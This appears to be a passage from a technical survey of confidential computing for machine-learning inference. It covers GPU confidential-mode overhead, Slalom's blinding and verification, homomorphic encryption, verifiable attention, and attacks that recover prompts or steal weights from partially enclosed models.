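The second experiment kept a fixed number of requests in progress. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 10–17%, and the larger model reached its limit sooner. With 32 requests in progress, the protected server was already full, and the typical wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds, versus 2.9 seconds on the unprotected server. With 40 or 50 requests, when both servers were close to their limits, the gap was only 9.7%. An operator who tested only a lightly loaded server could therefore buy too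 few GPUs.

When Schambach and colleagues sent requests one at a time, which avoids the queue, the wait rose by 38% for 32-token inputs and by 11% for 1,024-token inputs. Asad and Grunseid found that it rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds on a B200 with standard software and 64 requests at once.

Nvidia claims that confidential mode reaches "up to 98%" of normal speed. Its own measurements support that as a good result, but typical results were slightly lower. Across the seven load levels, throughput averaged about 95% of normal when inputs and outputs were both 1,024 tokens long, and about 97% with inputs of 8,192 tokens. Nvidia says it also measured the wait for the first token, but it does not publish the results.

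The independent figures for large models on Blackwell are close to Nvidia's, so a throughput loss of a few per cent is credible for a large model on well-prepared software. The same hardware lost more than a third of its throughput with a small model and standard software. The two Hopper tests don't show how much tuning would help on Hopper, because neither reports using the modifications that worked on Blackwell.

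### Why small workloads lose more

The multiplications run at almost full speed because the GPU works on decrypted data in its own memory. The slowdown comes from communication, and much of it is a fixed delay for each command the CPU sends. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per command in normal operation and 15.7 in confidential mode.

Suppose that one step of generation normally takes time *T* and requires *n* commands, each of which takes an extra time *d* in confidential mode. The share of throughput lost is

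*nd* / (*T* + *nd*).

In a test of the 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5-9B with eight requests, *T* was 4.51 milliseconds and the extra time *nd* was 2.28 milliseconds, a loss of 34%. If *T* had been 22 milliseconds, with the same *nd*, the loss would have been only 9%. Larger batches and longer inputs give the GPU more arithmetic per command, which makes *T* longer without adding much to *nd*.

Software can also reduce *n*. CUDA graphs record a sequence of commands once and let the GPU replay it on a single instruction. In Asad and Grunseid's artificial loop of 181 commands, confidential mode lengthened a step from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds when the CPU sent every command separately, but only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds when the whole step was recorded as one graph. The researchers call the extra 12 microseconds per command a minimum, and the delay must have been higher in this test, because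 12 microseconds per command explains only about 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds lost when commands were sent separately.

Confidential mode also slows inference by making the GPU wait. After each step, the server copies the new tokens from the GPU to main memory. Normally the GPU starts the next step during this copy, but in confidential mode the copy goes through the bounce buffer and holds up the program that schedules the work. With Qwen3-8B and 64 requests, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread removed nearly all of this loss. In mid-2026 the fix was not yet standard in common serving software, so two operators with identical hardware could see very different speeds.

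Large transfers between CPU and GPU slow down the most. A single CPU core does the encryption for each GPU, which limits the transfer speed to at most about 10 gigabytes per second, and adding threads does not help. Asad and Grunseid measured 51.6 gigabytes per second without protection. At these rates, 70 gigabytes of weights take 7 seconds to load instead of about 1.4. The delay hardly matters if the weights then stay on the GPU for days, but it matters a lot if the server keeps switching between models or moves the KV cache to main memory and back.

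Encryption between GPUs slows inference by an amount that depends on how the operator divides the model. If several GPUs share every layer, they must combine their partial results after each one. Encryption reduces the speed of these exchanges by about 10%, and short messages take four times as long. Processing a prompt requires large exchanges, while generating each new token requires only small ones. When eight GPUs ran MiniMax-M2.7 on 1,024-token prompts, the performance loss was 14.4% for 256-token answers and 1.1% for 2,048-token answers. Both figures come from single runs with an error of about 2 percentage points, and repeated runs put the loss for the longer answers at around 3%. Using four GPUs halved that loss to 1.5% and kept 94% of the eight-GPU throughput.

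A model's size alone is a poor guide to how much performance it will lose. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B lost more than the smaller Mistral-7B. One possible reason is that Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token, fewer than Mistral-7B uses, so the GPU may have less arithmetic to do per command. The researchers did not measure where the time went, so this explanation is a guess.

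Newer hardware may remove part of the overhead. A standard called TDISP lets a confidential virtual machine accept a GPU as a trusted device. The PCIe link then encrypts the data, so the bounce buffers become unnecessary. Blackwell is designed for this, but the CPU, firmware and driver must also support it. Asad and Grunseid's 2026 system did not yet have that support.

### What the user still has to trust

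Running the whole model inside protected hardware prevents the host from reading the data, but many other parties and components still can.

The boundary includes anyone who can log in to the virtual machine. Many cloud services manage their software with Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a command line inside a running machine. Schambach and colleagues point out that this also gives administrators full control of a confidential virtual machine. Memory encryption does not stop them because they are already inside the boundary. Schambach and colleagues' system, EnclaveX, attests each application separately, releases keys only to applications that pass, and disables the functions that copy a program's memory to a file. It added no measurable slowdown to inference, but the user must trust the extra software that performs these checks.

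Nvidia's software is a larger unknown. Gu and colleagues identified six paths by which data travel between the virtual machine and the H100. The only path they could not examine carries the weights, the users' data and the GPU's programs. Nvidia does not publish the source code of the components that control this path, so they could only infer what those components ought to do.

On other paths, the queue pointers and progress signals are unprotected, which puts integrity at risk as well as confidentiality. By changing them, the host might be able to reorder, repeat or skip commands that it cannot read, or tamper with the signal that the GPU has finished erasing memory. The researchers did not demonstrate an attack that changed a model's answer. They reported these findings to Nvidia.

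Users also depend on the operator's settings, unless they check these themselves. Wang and colleagues ran their benchmark with Secure Boot off, so the virtual machine did not check the signatures of its own start-up software. Nvidia's GPUs have a developer mode that encrypts traffic as usual but turns on performance counters that could reveal what a program is doing. Nvidia warns that a GPU in this mode accepts work without first passing attestation. An attestation report would show the setting, but only to a user who requests and reads it.

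The CPU makers' threat models still exclude side channels and physical attacks. If a tap on the memory bus exposes the virtual machine's keys, the GPU's protections fail too, because the GPU accepts any command from that machine.

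## How can an enclave use a GPU it does not trust?

Many GPUs have no confidential mode. An enclave on the CPU can still give such a GPU most of the work if it disguises any secret data before sending it and checks the results that come back. Tramèr and Boneh's Slalom, which predates Nvidia's Hopper by several years, does both. It has separate mechanisms for integrity and input privacy, so an operator can use either or both.

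Slalom's enclave sends every linear layer to the GPU and computes the non-linear functions itself. Keeping these functions costs the enclave little, because they make up only about 1.5% of the computation when VGG16 runs on one CPU thread. Linear layers also have a property that blinding needs. For any two inputs *x* and *r*,

(*x* + *r*)*W* = *xW* + *rW*.

Tramèr and Boneh write the input as a row to the left of the matrix, so a layer computes *xW* instead of *Wx*, which changes only the layout. A function that sets negative numbers to zero is not linear. It turns −3 and 5 into 0 and 5, which add up to 5. But −3 and 5 add up to 2, which the function leaves unchanged.

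The enclave and the GPU have to exchange data at every linear layer. For VGG16 this is over 50 megabytes per image, which would take too long to send over the internet but is manageable between two processors in the same machine.

### Whole numbers modulo a prime

Neural networks normally compute with fractions, and the processor rounds each intermediate result. Two processors that are both working correctly can get slightly different totals if they add the same numbers in different orders, so an exact check would reject some correct answers. Fractions also make it hard to hide a value by adding a random number to it. If the random number lies between 0 and 1,000, a total of 1,003 reveals to the host that the hidden value is at least 3.

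Slalom avoids both problems by computing with whole numbers modulo a prime *p*, keeping only the remainder after division by *p*. It multiplies every input and weight by 256 and rounds, so 0.3 becomes 77. A product of two such numbers carries the factor 256 twice, so after each layer Slalom divides by 256 and rounds again. The prime *p* is 2²⁴ − 3, or 16,777,213, large enough that the values in the tested networks do not wrap around. The rounding lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point. VGG16 fell from 71.0% to 70.6% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

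### Checking the GPU's answer

A small example with the modulus 1009 shows how the check works. All the numbers in it stay below 1009, so nothing wraps around. The enclave has the input *x* = (5, 6) and the weights *W* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], and it asks the GPU for

*y* = *xW* = (5·1 + 6·3, 5·2 + 6·4) = (23, 34).

Slalom checks the GPU's answer with a test that Freivalds published in 1977, because an enclave that repeated the multiplication would not need the GPU. The enclave picks a secret random vector *s*, here (2, 7), and compares *y·s* with *x·*(*Ws*). If the answer is correct, the two must be equal, since (*xW*)*s* and *x*(*Ws*) are the same product.

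- *Ws* = (1·2 + 2·7, 3·2 + 4·7) = (16, 34)
- *x·*(*Ws*) = 5·16 + 6·34 = 284
- *y·s* = 23·2 + 34·7 = 284

If the GPU returns (23, 35) instead, *y·s* is 291 and the enclave rejects the answer. A correct answer always passes the check.

Some wrong answers pass too. The answer (30, 32) gives 30·2 + 32·7 = 284. It differs from the right one by *e* = (7, −2), and *e·s* = 14 − 14 = 0. A host that knew *s* could construct wrong answers that pass.

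A host that does not know *s* can pass the check with a wrong answer only by chance. A wrong answer is *xW* + *e*, where at least one number in *e* is not zero, and it passes only if *e·s* = 0. Suppose the first number, *e₁*, is not zero. Whatever the other numbers in *s* are, exactly one value of *s₁* makes *e·s* zero, because *e₁s₁* = *c* has exactly one solution modulo a prime. If the enclave drew *s₁* at random from a set *S* of size |*S*|, the chance that it drew this value is at most 1/|*S*|. In the example, *S* contains all 1009 remainders, so a wrong answer passes with probability 1/1009. Repeating the check with *k* independent vectors lowers the bound to 1/|*S*|*ᵏ*.

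Slalom draws its random numbers from the roughly one million whole numbers between −2¹⁹ and 2¹⁹, and checks every layer twice. The chance that a wrong result for one layer passes both checks is therefore less than 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about 1 in 1.1 trillion. For a network with 50 layers, the chances add up to at most 50 in 1.1 trillion, which is the 1 in 22 billion mentioned earlier. One check with 2⁴⁰ possible values would be equally reliable, but the products could then be too large for the processor's floating-point format to represent exactly.

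The person or program that runs the check must have the weights, or at least *Ws*. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a proposal for auditing language models, points out that a published fingerprint of secret weights is not enough, because nobody can multiply a fingerprint by *s*. A remote user of a proprietary model therefore cannot run Freivalds' check, but the enclave can run it for them because the model owner has loaded the model there.

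### Doing part of the check in advance

Checking a product of two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes 3*n*² multiplications, instead of the *n*³ needed to compute it. With a single input row, however, computing *Ws* takes as many multiplications as computing *xW*, so the enclave would save nothing.

The weights stay the same between requests, so Slalom avoids this by computing *Ws* once, before any requests arrive. Each check then takes one multiplication per input value and one per output value. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that is 8,192 multiplications, or 16,384 for Slalom's two rounds, compared with 16.8 million for the layer itself.

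The enclave also no longer needs to hold the weights during inference. It stores *s* and the precomputed products instead. This reduces the memory needed for VGG16 from 550 to 36 megabytes, which avoids paging on early SGX processors.

### Hiding the input from the GPU

In the check above, the GPU still receives *x*. To hide *x*, the enclave first adds a secret random vector *r* to it, which is called additive blinding. With *r* = (10, 20), the example runs as follows.

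1. Before the request arrives, the enclave computes the correction *rW* = (70, 100).
2. When it has *x*, it sends the GPU the masked input *x* + *r* = (15, 26).
3. The GPU multiplies this by *W* and returns (93, 134).
4. The enclave subtracts the correction and gets (23, 34), which is *xW*.
5. It runs Freivalds' check on this result, applies the non-linear function, and moves on to the next layer with a new mask.

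The GPU learns nothing about *x* from (15, 26), because the mask works as a one-time pad, like the random number in the earlier risk score example. In practice, Slalom generates *r* from a short seed with a cryptographic random number generator, so privacy also depends on the generator being secure.

Computing *rW* in step 1 takes as much work as computing *xW*, and the enclave needs a new correction for every layer of every request. Blinding therefore moves work to times when the enclave is idle, but doesn't reduce the total. The enclave encrypts the corrections and stores them in ordinary memory or on disk, then loads them as requests come in. Tramèr and Boneh recommend this for services whose requests arrive at irregular intervals. A server that is busy around the clock would have no idle time to prepare the corrections.

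### Why *s* can be reused and *r* cannot

The vector *s* and all numbers computed from it stay inside the enclave. The host learns at most whether its answers passed, so the enclave can use the same *s* for every layer and every request. Each check gives a cheating host another chance to guess right, so the probability that it ever succeeds grows at most in proportion to the number of checks. For a 50-layer network, the bound rises from 1 in 22 billion for one run to about 1 in 22,000 after a million runs. For more certainty, the enclave can choose a new *s* from time to time and recompute *Ws*.

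The mask *r* is also secret, but the host sees *x* + *r*. If the enclave used the same *r* for two inputs, the host could subtract one masked input from the other to get the difference between the inputs themselves. The enclave must therefore use each *r* only once.

### How fast Slalom was

Tramèr and Boneh tested Slalom in 2018 on a desktop computer with an Nvidia Titan XP graphics card and an Intel processor that supported SGX. The table shows how many times more images per second Slalom processed than the whole network running inside the enclave on one thread.

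| Network | Integrity only | Input privacy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3 | 13.0 | 10.7 |
| MobileNet | 3.6 | Not given | Not given |
| MobileNet, fused | 6.4 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| ResNets with 18 to 152 layers | 6.6–14.4 | Not given | 4.4–9.0 |

MobileNet, a classifier for phones, gains the least because its design already minimizes the arithmetic in each layer, and a check takes at least one multiplication per input and output. The fused version omits some of the non-linear functions, so the enclave can check two linear steps as one. The private ResNet runs did all the necessary operations but used placeholder corrections, so they show the speed but their outputs are not valid.

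The privacy columns cover only the time after a request arrives and exclude the time spent preparing the corrections. Blinding slows even this stage because masked numbers spread over the full range up to *p*, so the GPU needs a slower, more precise number format to multiply them exactly.

Slalom was still much slower than an unprotected GPU. With MobileNet, the enclave alone classified 16 images per second and the GPU alone about 900, so Slalom's 3.6-fold speedup over the enclave brings it to roughly 58. The GPU accounted for at most 10% of Slalom's running time. The enclave spent the rest on checks, masks and non-linear functions, so a faster GPU would have helped little.

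Some of the gain on VGG16 came from SGX's small memory, but the method also worked without that limit. When Tramèr and Boneh repeated the tests on the same processor outside SGX, checking the GPU's answers was 19.5 times as fast as computing them for VGG16 and up to 8.9 times as fast for MobileNet. Unlike in 2018, a model owner can now instead rent a GPU that is itself part of the enclave.

Slalom leaves the weights visible to the host, because the untrusted GPU needs *W* to compute *xW*. The method therefore suits models that belong to the host or that anyone can download. A company that wants to run a secret model on someone else's machine needs a method that also hides the weights.

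### Cryptography without an enclave

Slalom's guarantees fail if the enclave leaks *s* or *r*. Purely cryptographic methods avoid this dependence on hardware, but they are slow. The largest network that SafetyNets tested was a four-layer speech model, which processed about 13 inputs per second on a laptop. Tramèr and Boneh's enclave ran the same model at over 3,500 per second. Gazelle needed 3.5 seconds and 300 megabytes of communication to classify one small image with an eight-layer network, while the enclave classified 450 images per second. The computers differed, but not by enough to explain these gaps.

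Gazelle relies partly on homomorphic encryption, which allows a server to compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The user encrypts the input and keeps the key, and the server returns an encrypted result. Most current work on running language models this way uses a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one encrypted block. The server can only add and multiply these blocks, so it has to replace functions such as exponentials with polynomials. Every multiplication uses up some of a block's capacity, and after a limited number the server has to refresh the block in a slow step called bootstrapping.

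By late 2026 researchers could run small language models this way. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) report processing a 128-token prompt with the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 in 366 seconds on one H100, compared with 1,652 seconds for an older method on the same hardware. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) cut the time for a prompt of this length to 85 seconds on one workstation GPU and 22 seconds on eight.

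Those times cover only reading the prompt. Generating the answer is harder to speed up, because CKKS is efficient when it processes many numbers at once, but generation handles one token at a time. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combines CKKS with a second scheme that looks up the values of non-linear functions in encrypted tables. One token from the same Llama model still takes 5.2 to 6.8 minutes on an A100, an Nvidia GPU from the generation before Hopper. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, a B200 in confidential mode took about 7 milliseconds per step with a model of similar size, and each step produced one token for each of eight requests.

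In most of these systems the user's computer also has to stay online, because it decrypts each result, chooses the next token and sends it back encrypted. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) describes the first system that runs the whole loop on the server. It takes 544 seconds per token on an H100 with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with a small fraction of Llama's weights. Yu and colleagues' method takes about 80 seconds per token on an older GPU with a GPT-2 model of the same size, but the user's computer chooses the token. Much of the difference probably comes from choosing the token under encryption, though the two systems differ in other ways.

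Smaller models are closer to practical use. Google's HEIR compiler converts trained models so that they run on encrypted inputs. *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* (Kun, 2026) presents four examples, including a credit card fraud detector and a recommendation model. According to a companion article, *Updates on HEIR Homomorphic Encryption* (Kun, 2026), the fraud detector takes 2 seconds on one CPU thread, compared with half a millisecond without encryption. The recommendation model takes 5 minutes on a CPU but about half a second on a GPU, which is about 50 times as long as the unencrypted version takes on a CPU.

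Kun thinks encrypted language models are still very far from practical, partly because they are slow and partly because their keys are so large. The server computes with a separate set of keys for each user, and for the largest HEIR examples a set takes up about 40 gigabytes. A million users would need more than 40 petabytes. Language models require hundreds of gigabytes per user. Kun therefore recommends homomorphic encryption for services that have few users and can tolerate delays, such as a manufacturer that analyses data from a customer's factory.

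Specialized chips may speed up computing on encrypted data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it*, an Intel prototype performs the underlying operations 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as a 24-core server processor. But the language-model systems above already run on GPUs, so they would see a smaller speedup.

Like the one-time pad, homomorphic encryption doesn't stop a dishonest server from altering a result that it cannot read. Fan et al. and Yu et al. both assume that the server follows the protocol. Protecting both secrets and outputs also requires a proof that the server did the right computation, which would make the system even slower.

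### Checking attention in language models

Slalom's way of splitting computation between the enclave and the GPU works poorly for language models because of attention, the step in which each token uses information from the tokens before it. The model computes three rows of numbers for every token, called its query, key and value. It multiplies a token's query by the key of each earlier token to get a score, then scales the score. A function called softmax takes the exponentials of the scaled scores and divides them by their sum, giving weights that add up to 1. The model uses these weights to average the values.

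Under Slalom's rules, the GPU would compute the scores and send them to the enclave, which would compute the exponentials and send the weights back to the GPU for averaging. A prompt of 6,000 tokens has 36 million pairs of tokens, and the model repeats the procedure in several parallel "heads" in every layer. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* reports that, for attention alone, this is slower than doing everything on the CPU.

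The system it proposes, VeriAttn, runs the entire attention step on the GPU. The GPU returns the exponentials and the weighted sums of the values to the enclave, which checks both.

The enclave checks the exponentials using the fact that multiplying them adds their exponents, which are the scores. Suppose the scores are 1 and 2, so the GPU should return *e*¹ and *e*², and the enclave has chosen the secret whole numbers 3 and 5. It raises the first result to the power 3 and the second to the power 5, multiplies them and takes the logarithm. The result should be 3·1 + 5·2 = 13. If the GPU had used 2.1 in place of the second score, the enclave would get 13.5. As in Freivalds' check, a host that knew the secret numbers could make its errors cancel out, for example by using the scores 1.5 and 1.7, which also give 13.

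The enclave can compute the expected total without computing any individual score. It multiplies each key by its secret number, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum by the query. It then needs one logarithm per token instead of one exponential for every pair of tokens.

For the weighted sums, VeriAttn uses a version of Freivalds' check for fractions. The secret vector comes from a normal distribution, and the enclave accepts any difference up to a tolerance *ε*, because honest results differ slightly through rounding. If a wrong result contains an error of size *σ*, one check accepts it with a probability of at most

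2Φ(*ε*/*σ*) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For an error ten times the tolerance this is about 8%, and ten independent checks reduce it to about 1 in 100 billion. But an error half the size of the tolerance could pass all ten checks with a probability of up to 63%. Slalom's exact arithmetic catches an error of any size, whereas VeriAttn is only reliable for errors well above the tolerance.

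The exponentials are still a lot of data to send to the enclave. VeriAttn divides them into blocks, so the enclave can check one block while another is in transit and the GPU computes a third.

Generating the answer creates another bottleneck if the keys and values in the KV cache outgrow the GPU's memory. The part that doesn't fit stays in the enclave, and copying it to the GPU for every new token can take longer than computing that part of the attention on the CPU. VeriAttn splits the work between the two processors. Each computes its own weighted sums and totals, and the enclave adds them together before the final division. Sending 40% to 60% of the entries to the GPU usually worked best, and was up to 1.7 times as fast as sending them all.

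The researchers tested VeriAttn in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia H20 GPU, on four models with 3 to 14 billion weights. With 6,000-token prompts, the first token arrived 2.60 to 3.38 times as fast as with the older division of labour, and 3.14 to 5.19 times as fast as on the CPU alone. With 10,000-token answers, tokens arrived 3.86 to 5.42 times as fast as with the older division and 2.21 to 3.15 times as fast as on the CPU alone. This second test limited the GPU to 2,000 tokens of KV cache, although the H20 could hold far more for a single request in its 96 gigabytes of memory. The gains in the second test therefore apply mainly to servers whose GPU memory is already full of other users' conversations.

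Checking a result took between one eleventh and one twentieth of the time needed to recompute it. The checks caught every injected error in 1,000 trials of each check and raised no false alarms in another 1,000. They also changed correct results so little that, in 100-token answers, every model ranked the same token first as it did in standard inference.

The injected errors were random changes of about 1% to individual numbers. A real attacker would choose the changes and might spread many small ones over several layers, each below the tolerance, to make the model pick a different word. The experiments did not include such an attack, so they are better evidence that VeriAttn catches faults than that it stops a skilled attacker. Cryptographic proofs would give a stronger guarantee, but one such system, zkLLM, took about 100 times as long in the same tests.

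VeriAttn also provides no confidentiality, because the GPU has access to both the prompt and the weights. Slalom's masks would be difficult to add. The enclave can compute the correction *rW* in advance only because *W* is fixed, but attention multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the prompt. The GPU also runs several steps in a row, including the exponentials, before it returns a result, so the enclave can't remove a mask between steps.

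## Do secrets survive when part of the model runs outside the enclave?

Slalom's masks hide the input from the GPU, but the enclave has to prepare them in advance, and the GPU still has access to the weights. Researchers have looked for designs that need less computation or protect more. Some leave part of the network outside the enclave unmasked, on the assumption that this part reveals little. Others use lighter masking than a one-time pad. The two secrets these designs protect are the user's input, which a host may be able to work out from the activations, and the owner's model, which it may be able to rebuild from the weights.

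### Enclosing both ends of an image classifier

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *YERBABUENA*, tried to protect the input. In their setting, a customer runs its own image classifier in a public cloud and does not want the cloud provider to see the images. The whole network would not fit into the SGX enclaves of the time, so YerbaBuena runs only the first layers and the last step in the enclave. The last step attaches names such as "sports car" to the output numbers. The middle layers run outside the enclave on faster hardware.

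The split follows from four principles. Without protection, the cloud provider must not get

1. the original input,
2. activations that resemble the input,
3. the weights of the layers that produced the exposed activations, or the ability to run its own inputs through those layers, and
4. the names of the classes.

Gu and colleagues illustrated the principles by tracing one photograph through a classifier with 1,000 classes. The photograph shows a car's dashboard, and a viewer can tell that the car is a Tesla travelling at 53 miles per hour through the Yerba Buena Tunnel, from San Francisco towards Oakland. The activations of the early layers, displayed as images, revealed almost as much as the photograph. The five most likely classes in the output were racer, beach wagon, limousine, sports car and cab, so anyone who could read the class names would know that the picture had to do with a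 car.

The third principle is necessary because software may be able to interpret activations of deeper layers that people cannot. An attacker who has the earlier weights can look for an input that would produce the same activations. An attacker who can only submit images can use them and the resulting activations to train a second network that reconstructs images from activations. YerbaBuena therefore keeps the early weights in the enclave and requires authenticated encryption for all inputs, which should prevent the host from submitting its own.

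This protection depends on the host not knowing the early layers. That is plausible if the customer owns the model, but not if anyone can download it. It is also implausible for most chatbots, because the company that runs the server usually owns the weights.

### Recovering prompts from hidden states

Each layer of a language model passes activations, also called hidden states, to the next. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on turning vectors like these back into text. Song and Raghunathan recovered individual words from embeddings, vectors that each represent a piece of text. Later attacks recovered whole sentences, either by searching for a text with a matching vector or by training a language model to translate vectors into text.

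Batan Arachchige and colleagues used a trained model of this kind to attack a system that sends its linear layers to an untrusted GPU without masking the data. The attacker was the service provider, who knew all the weights and reconstructed prompts with almost 80% accuracy. Moving the linear layers out of the enclave therefore exposes most of the prompt unless the enclave hides the data first.

One defence is to add random noise to the hidden states. Dong and others tried this without removing the noise later, and noise strong enough to hinder reconstruction also made the model's answers much worse. SpliTEE removes the noise from the GPU's result, just as Slalom removes its masks.

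SpliTEE keeps the model's ordinary fractions, while Slalom uses whole numbers. Using whole numbers reduces accuracy somewhat, by up to 1.9% in a later system that applied Slalom's method to language models. Keeping fractions limits how large the noise can be, because a processor stores only a fixed number of digits. A processor that stores seven digits rounds 50,000 + 1.234567 to 50,001.23, and subtracting 50,000 then leaves only 1.23. The noise has to be large enough to hide the input but small enough to preserve the digits that matter.

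SpliTEE draws the noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation Δ/*ε*. Δ is an upper limit on how far apart two tokens' vectors can be at that point in the network, and a smaller *ε* means more privacy. Before most of the outsourced layers, the model rescales each token's vector, which keeps Δ within known bounds. One linear layer in each block follows a function whose output can vary much more. Outsourcing that layer would require so much noise that SpliTEE keeps it in the enclave.

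The parameter *ε* limits how much the host can learn from one noisy vector. Suppose the host knows every token of the prompt but one, and has narrowed that one to two candidates. Using the vector to choose between them is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean *ε*, both with standard deviation 1. If *ε* is small, the two distributions almost coincide and the host can do little better than guess.

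This guarantee covers only one outsourced operation. After *k* operations, *ε* effectively grows to √*k* · *ε*, so 10,000 operations make it 100 times as large. A language model reaches 10,000 quickly because it outsources several operations in every layer for every new token. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge this, but their guarantee doesn't account for repeated operations because the noise needed to do so would overwhelm the computation.

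They rely instead on a second experiment, in which they trained the attacking model on noisy data. The model did not do significantly better than guessing tokens that unrelated prompts often share. This is good evidence that this attack fails, but a different attack might combine many noisy views of the same prompt more effectively. Slalom's masks do not have this weakness as long as the enclave uses each one only once.

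In tests with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, SpliTEE was almost twice as fast as running the whole model in an Intel TDX virtual machine, and at most 43% faster than a version of Slalom for language models. An unprotected GPU was 10 to 27 times as fast as the virtual machine, so SpliTEE recovers only a small part of the speed lost by using the enclave.

### Enclosing selected layers to protect the weights

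On a phone, the user may see the input but should not see the weights. Running a whole network in the phone's enclave can make it up to 50 times slower, so many designs put only the parts that seem most sensitive inside the enclave. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) sorted ten such designs into five types and tested one of each.

| Design | What stays in the enclave | What the phone's owner can see |
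|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | All earlier layers |
| Serdab | The first four layers | All later layers |
| Magnitude | The 1% of weights with the largest absolute values, and the non-linear layers | The other 99% of the weights |
| Soter | A random 20% of the layers | The other layers, multiplied by a secret number |
| ShadowNet | The non-linear layers | The linear layers in scrambled form |

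The thief in these tests tried to train a copy of the model. It could see everything outside the enclave and could ask the model to label some inputs, fewer than 1% of the number in the model's training data. Zhang and colleagues compared the results with two extremes: an enclave that holds the whole model and returns only a label, which limits the thief to a black-box attack using the model's answers, and an enclave that holds nothing, which leaves the thief with all the weights.

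Across the models and datasets in the study, attackers who targeted the five designs produced copies 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as those from a black-box attack. With no protection, the copies were 4.24 times as accurate, so the designs prevented only a small part of the theft. Attacks on these designs that tried to identify which records a model had been trained on were 1.16 to 1.28 times as accurate as in the black-box case, compared with 1.36 times for an unprotected model.

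The designs failed largely because developers usually fine-tune a public model, continuing its training on their own data, rather than training one from scratch. A thief can download the same public model, replace its weights with the exposed ones where possible, and use the few labelled inputs to train the rest. The public model already contains a rough version of the hidden layers, so the thief has less to reconstruct. Fine-tuning also changes weights throughout the network, so the exposed layers contain some of what the developer wanted to protect.

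Running more layers inside the enclave helps, but Zhang and colleagues found no general rule for how many are enough. The best compromise between speed and security varied by model and dataset, so a developer would have to attack each new model to find it.

With TEESlice, the paper's own design, the developer decides what to hide before training rather than after. The developer leaves the public model unchanged and trains additional pieces, called slices, on the private data. The public model runs on the GPU and the slices stay in the enclave. The slices start out large, and an algorithm then removes as much of them as it can without lowering accuracy too far. In the tests, TEESlice was as hard to steal from as a fully enclosed model and as accurate as an ordinary one, with less than a tenth of the overhead of the earlier designs.

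TEESlice avoids the problem because the weights it exposes were already public. It therefore suits developers who adapt a public model. A company that trained its entire model itself has no public weights to leave outside the enclave.

### Scrambling the exposed weights

Other designs send all the large matrices to the GPU but scramble them first. In the earlier example, the input was *x* = (5, 6), the columns of *W* were (1, 3) and (2, 4), and the correct result was (23, 34). Suppose the enclave multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 5, then swaps them. The GPU receives the columns (10, 20) and (2, 6) and returns (170, 46). The enclave swaps these numbers back and divides them by 2 and 5, which gives (23, 34).

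The scrambling has to be this simple to be worthwhile. Adding an independent random number to every weight would hide the weights much better. But the enclave would then have to multiply each input by the matrix of random numbers to correct the result, which is as much work as multiplying by the weights. The enclave cannot compute this product in advance, as it can with Slalom's corrections, because the product depends on the input.

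Scaling and swapping columns doesn't change their directions. The column (2, 6) is longer than (1, 3) but points in the same direction. If the public model has (1, 2.9) in the original column's position, a thief can easily match it to (2, 6). *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a 2025 attack called ArrowMatch used this similarity to undo the scrambling in five widely used designs. The thief needed some labelled inputs only to adjust the columns' lengths.

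The inventors of ArrowMatch proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which changes the directions as well. It replaces each column *wᵢ* with

*pᵢwᵢ* + *qᵢv*,

where *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are secret numbers and *v* is a secret vector that all the columns share. It then shuffles the columns. With *p* = 2, *q* = 1 and *v* = (3, 7), the column (1, 3) becomes (5, 13), and the GPU returns 103 for it. The enclave computes *x·v* = 57, subtracts this to get 46, and divides by 2 to get 23. It needs *x·v* only once for the whole matrix, so the correction is cheap. ArrowMatch did little better against ArrowCloak than a black-box attack.

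### How ArrowCloak failed

The ArrowCloak paper also argued that unscrambling the weights was as hard as learning with errors, a well-known problem in cryptography. The problem is to find *s*, given a random matrix *A* and the vector *b* = *As* + *e* modulo *q*, where *e* consists of small random errors. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible for suitable parameters.

Liu and colleagues found that the argument ran in the wrong direction. A proof that ArrowCloak is secure would have to show that anyone who could break it could also solve learning with errors. The argument showed only that the unscrambling problem can be written in a similar form, which is also true of some easy problems. The similarity was also incomplete, because *A* is random and independent of *e* in learning with errors, but both depend on the same secret weights in ArrowCloak. A separate paper, *MOSAIC*, had pointed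 out a flaw in the argument a few weeks earlier.

The system with the faulty proof was also easy to break. In August 2026, Liu and colleagues presented an attack called ArrowRevelio. It works because every scrambled column contains a multiple of the same vector *v*, which is hard to see in a single column but is the strongest pattern in the matrix as a whole. In the layers examined from three models, the attack found the direction of *v* to within 0.032 degrees. Once an attacker ignores that direction, what remains of the columns resembles the public model again.

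The attack restored at least 99.92% of the columns to their correct positions in all six test cases. For the three text and image classifiers, the recovered model matched the original's predictions on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs. Recovered image generators reproduced the main subject of a picture but got some details wrong. The attack needed no outputs from the protected model, and it took under 12 seconds for BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million weights.

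The attack needs the public model that the developer started from. With a GPT-2 model that someone else had trained separately, it placed only 0.09% of the columns correctly. An attacker can test several candidates and pick the one that fits best, but a developer who never published the starting model would be safe from this attack.

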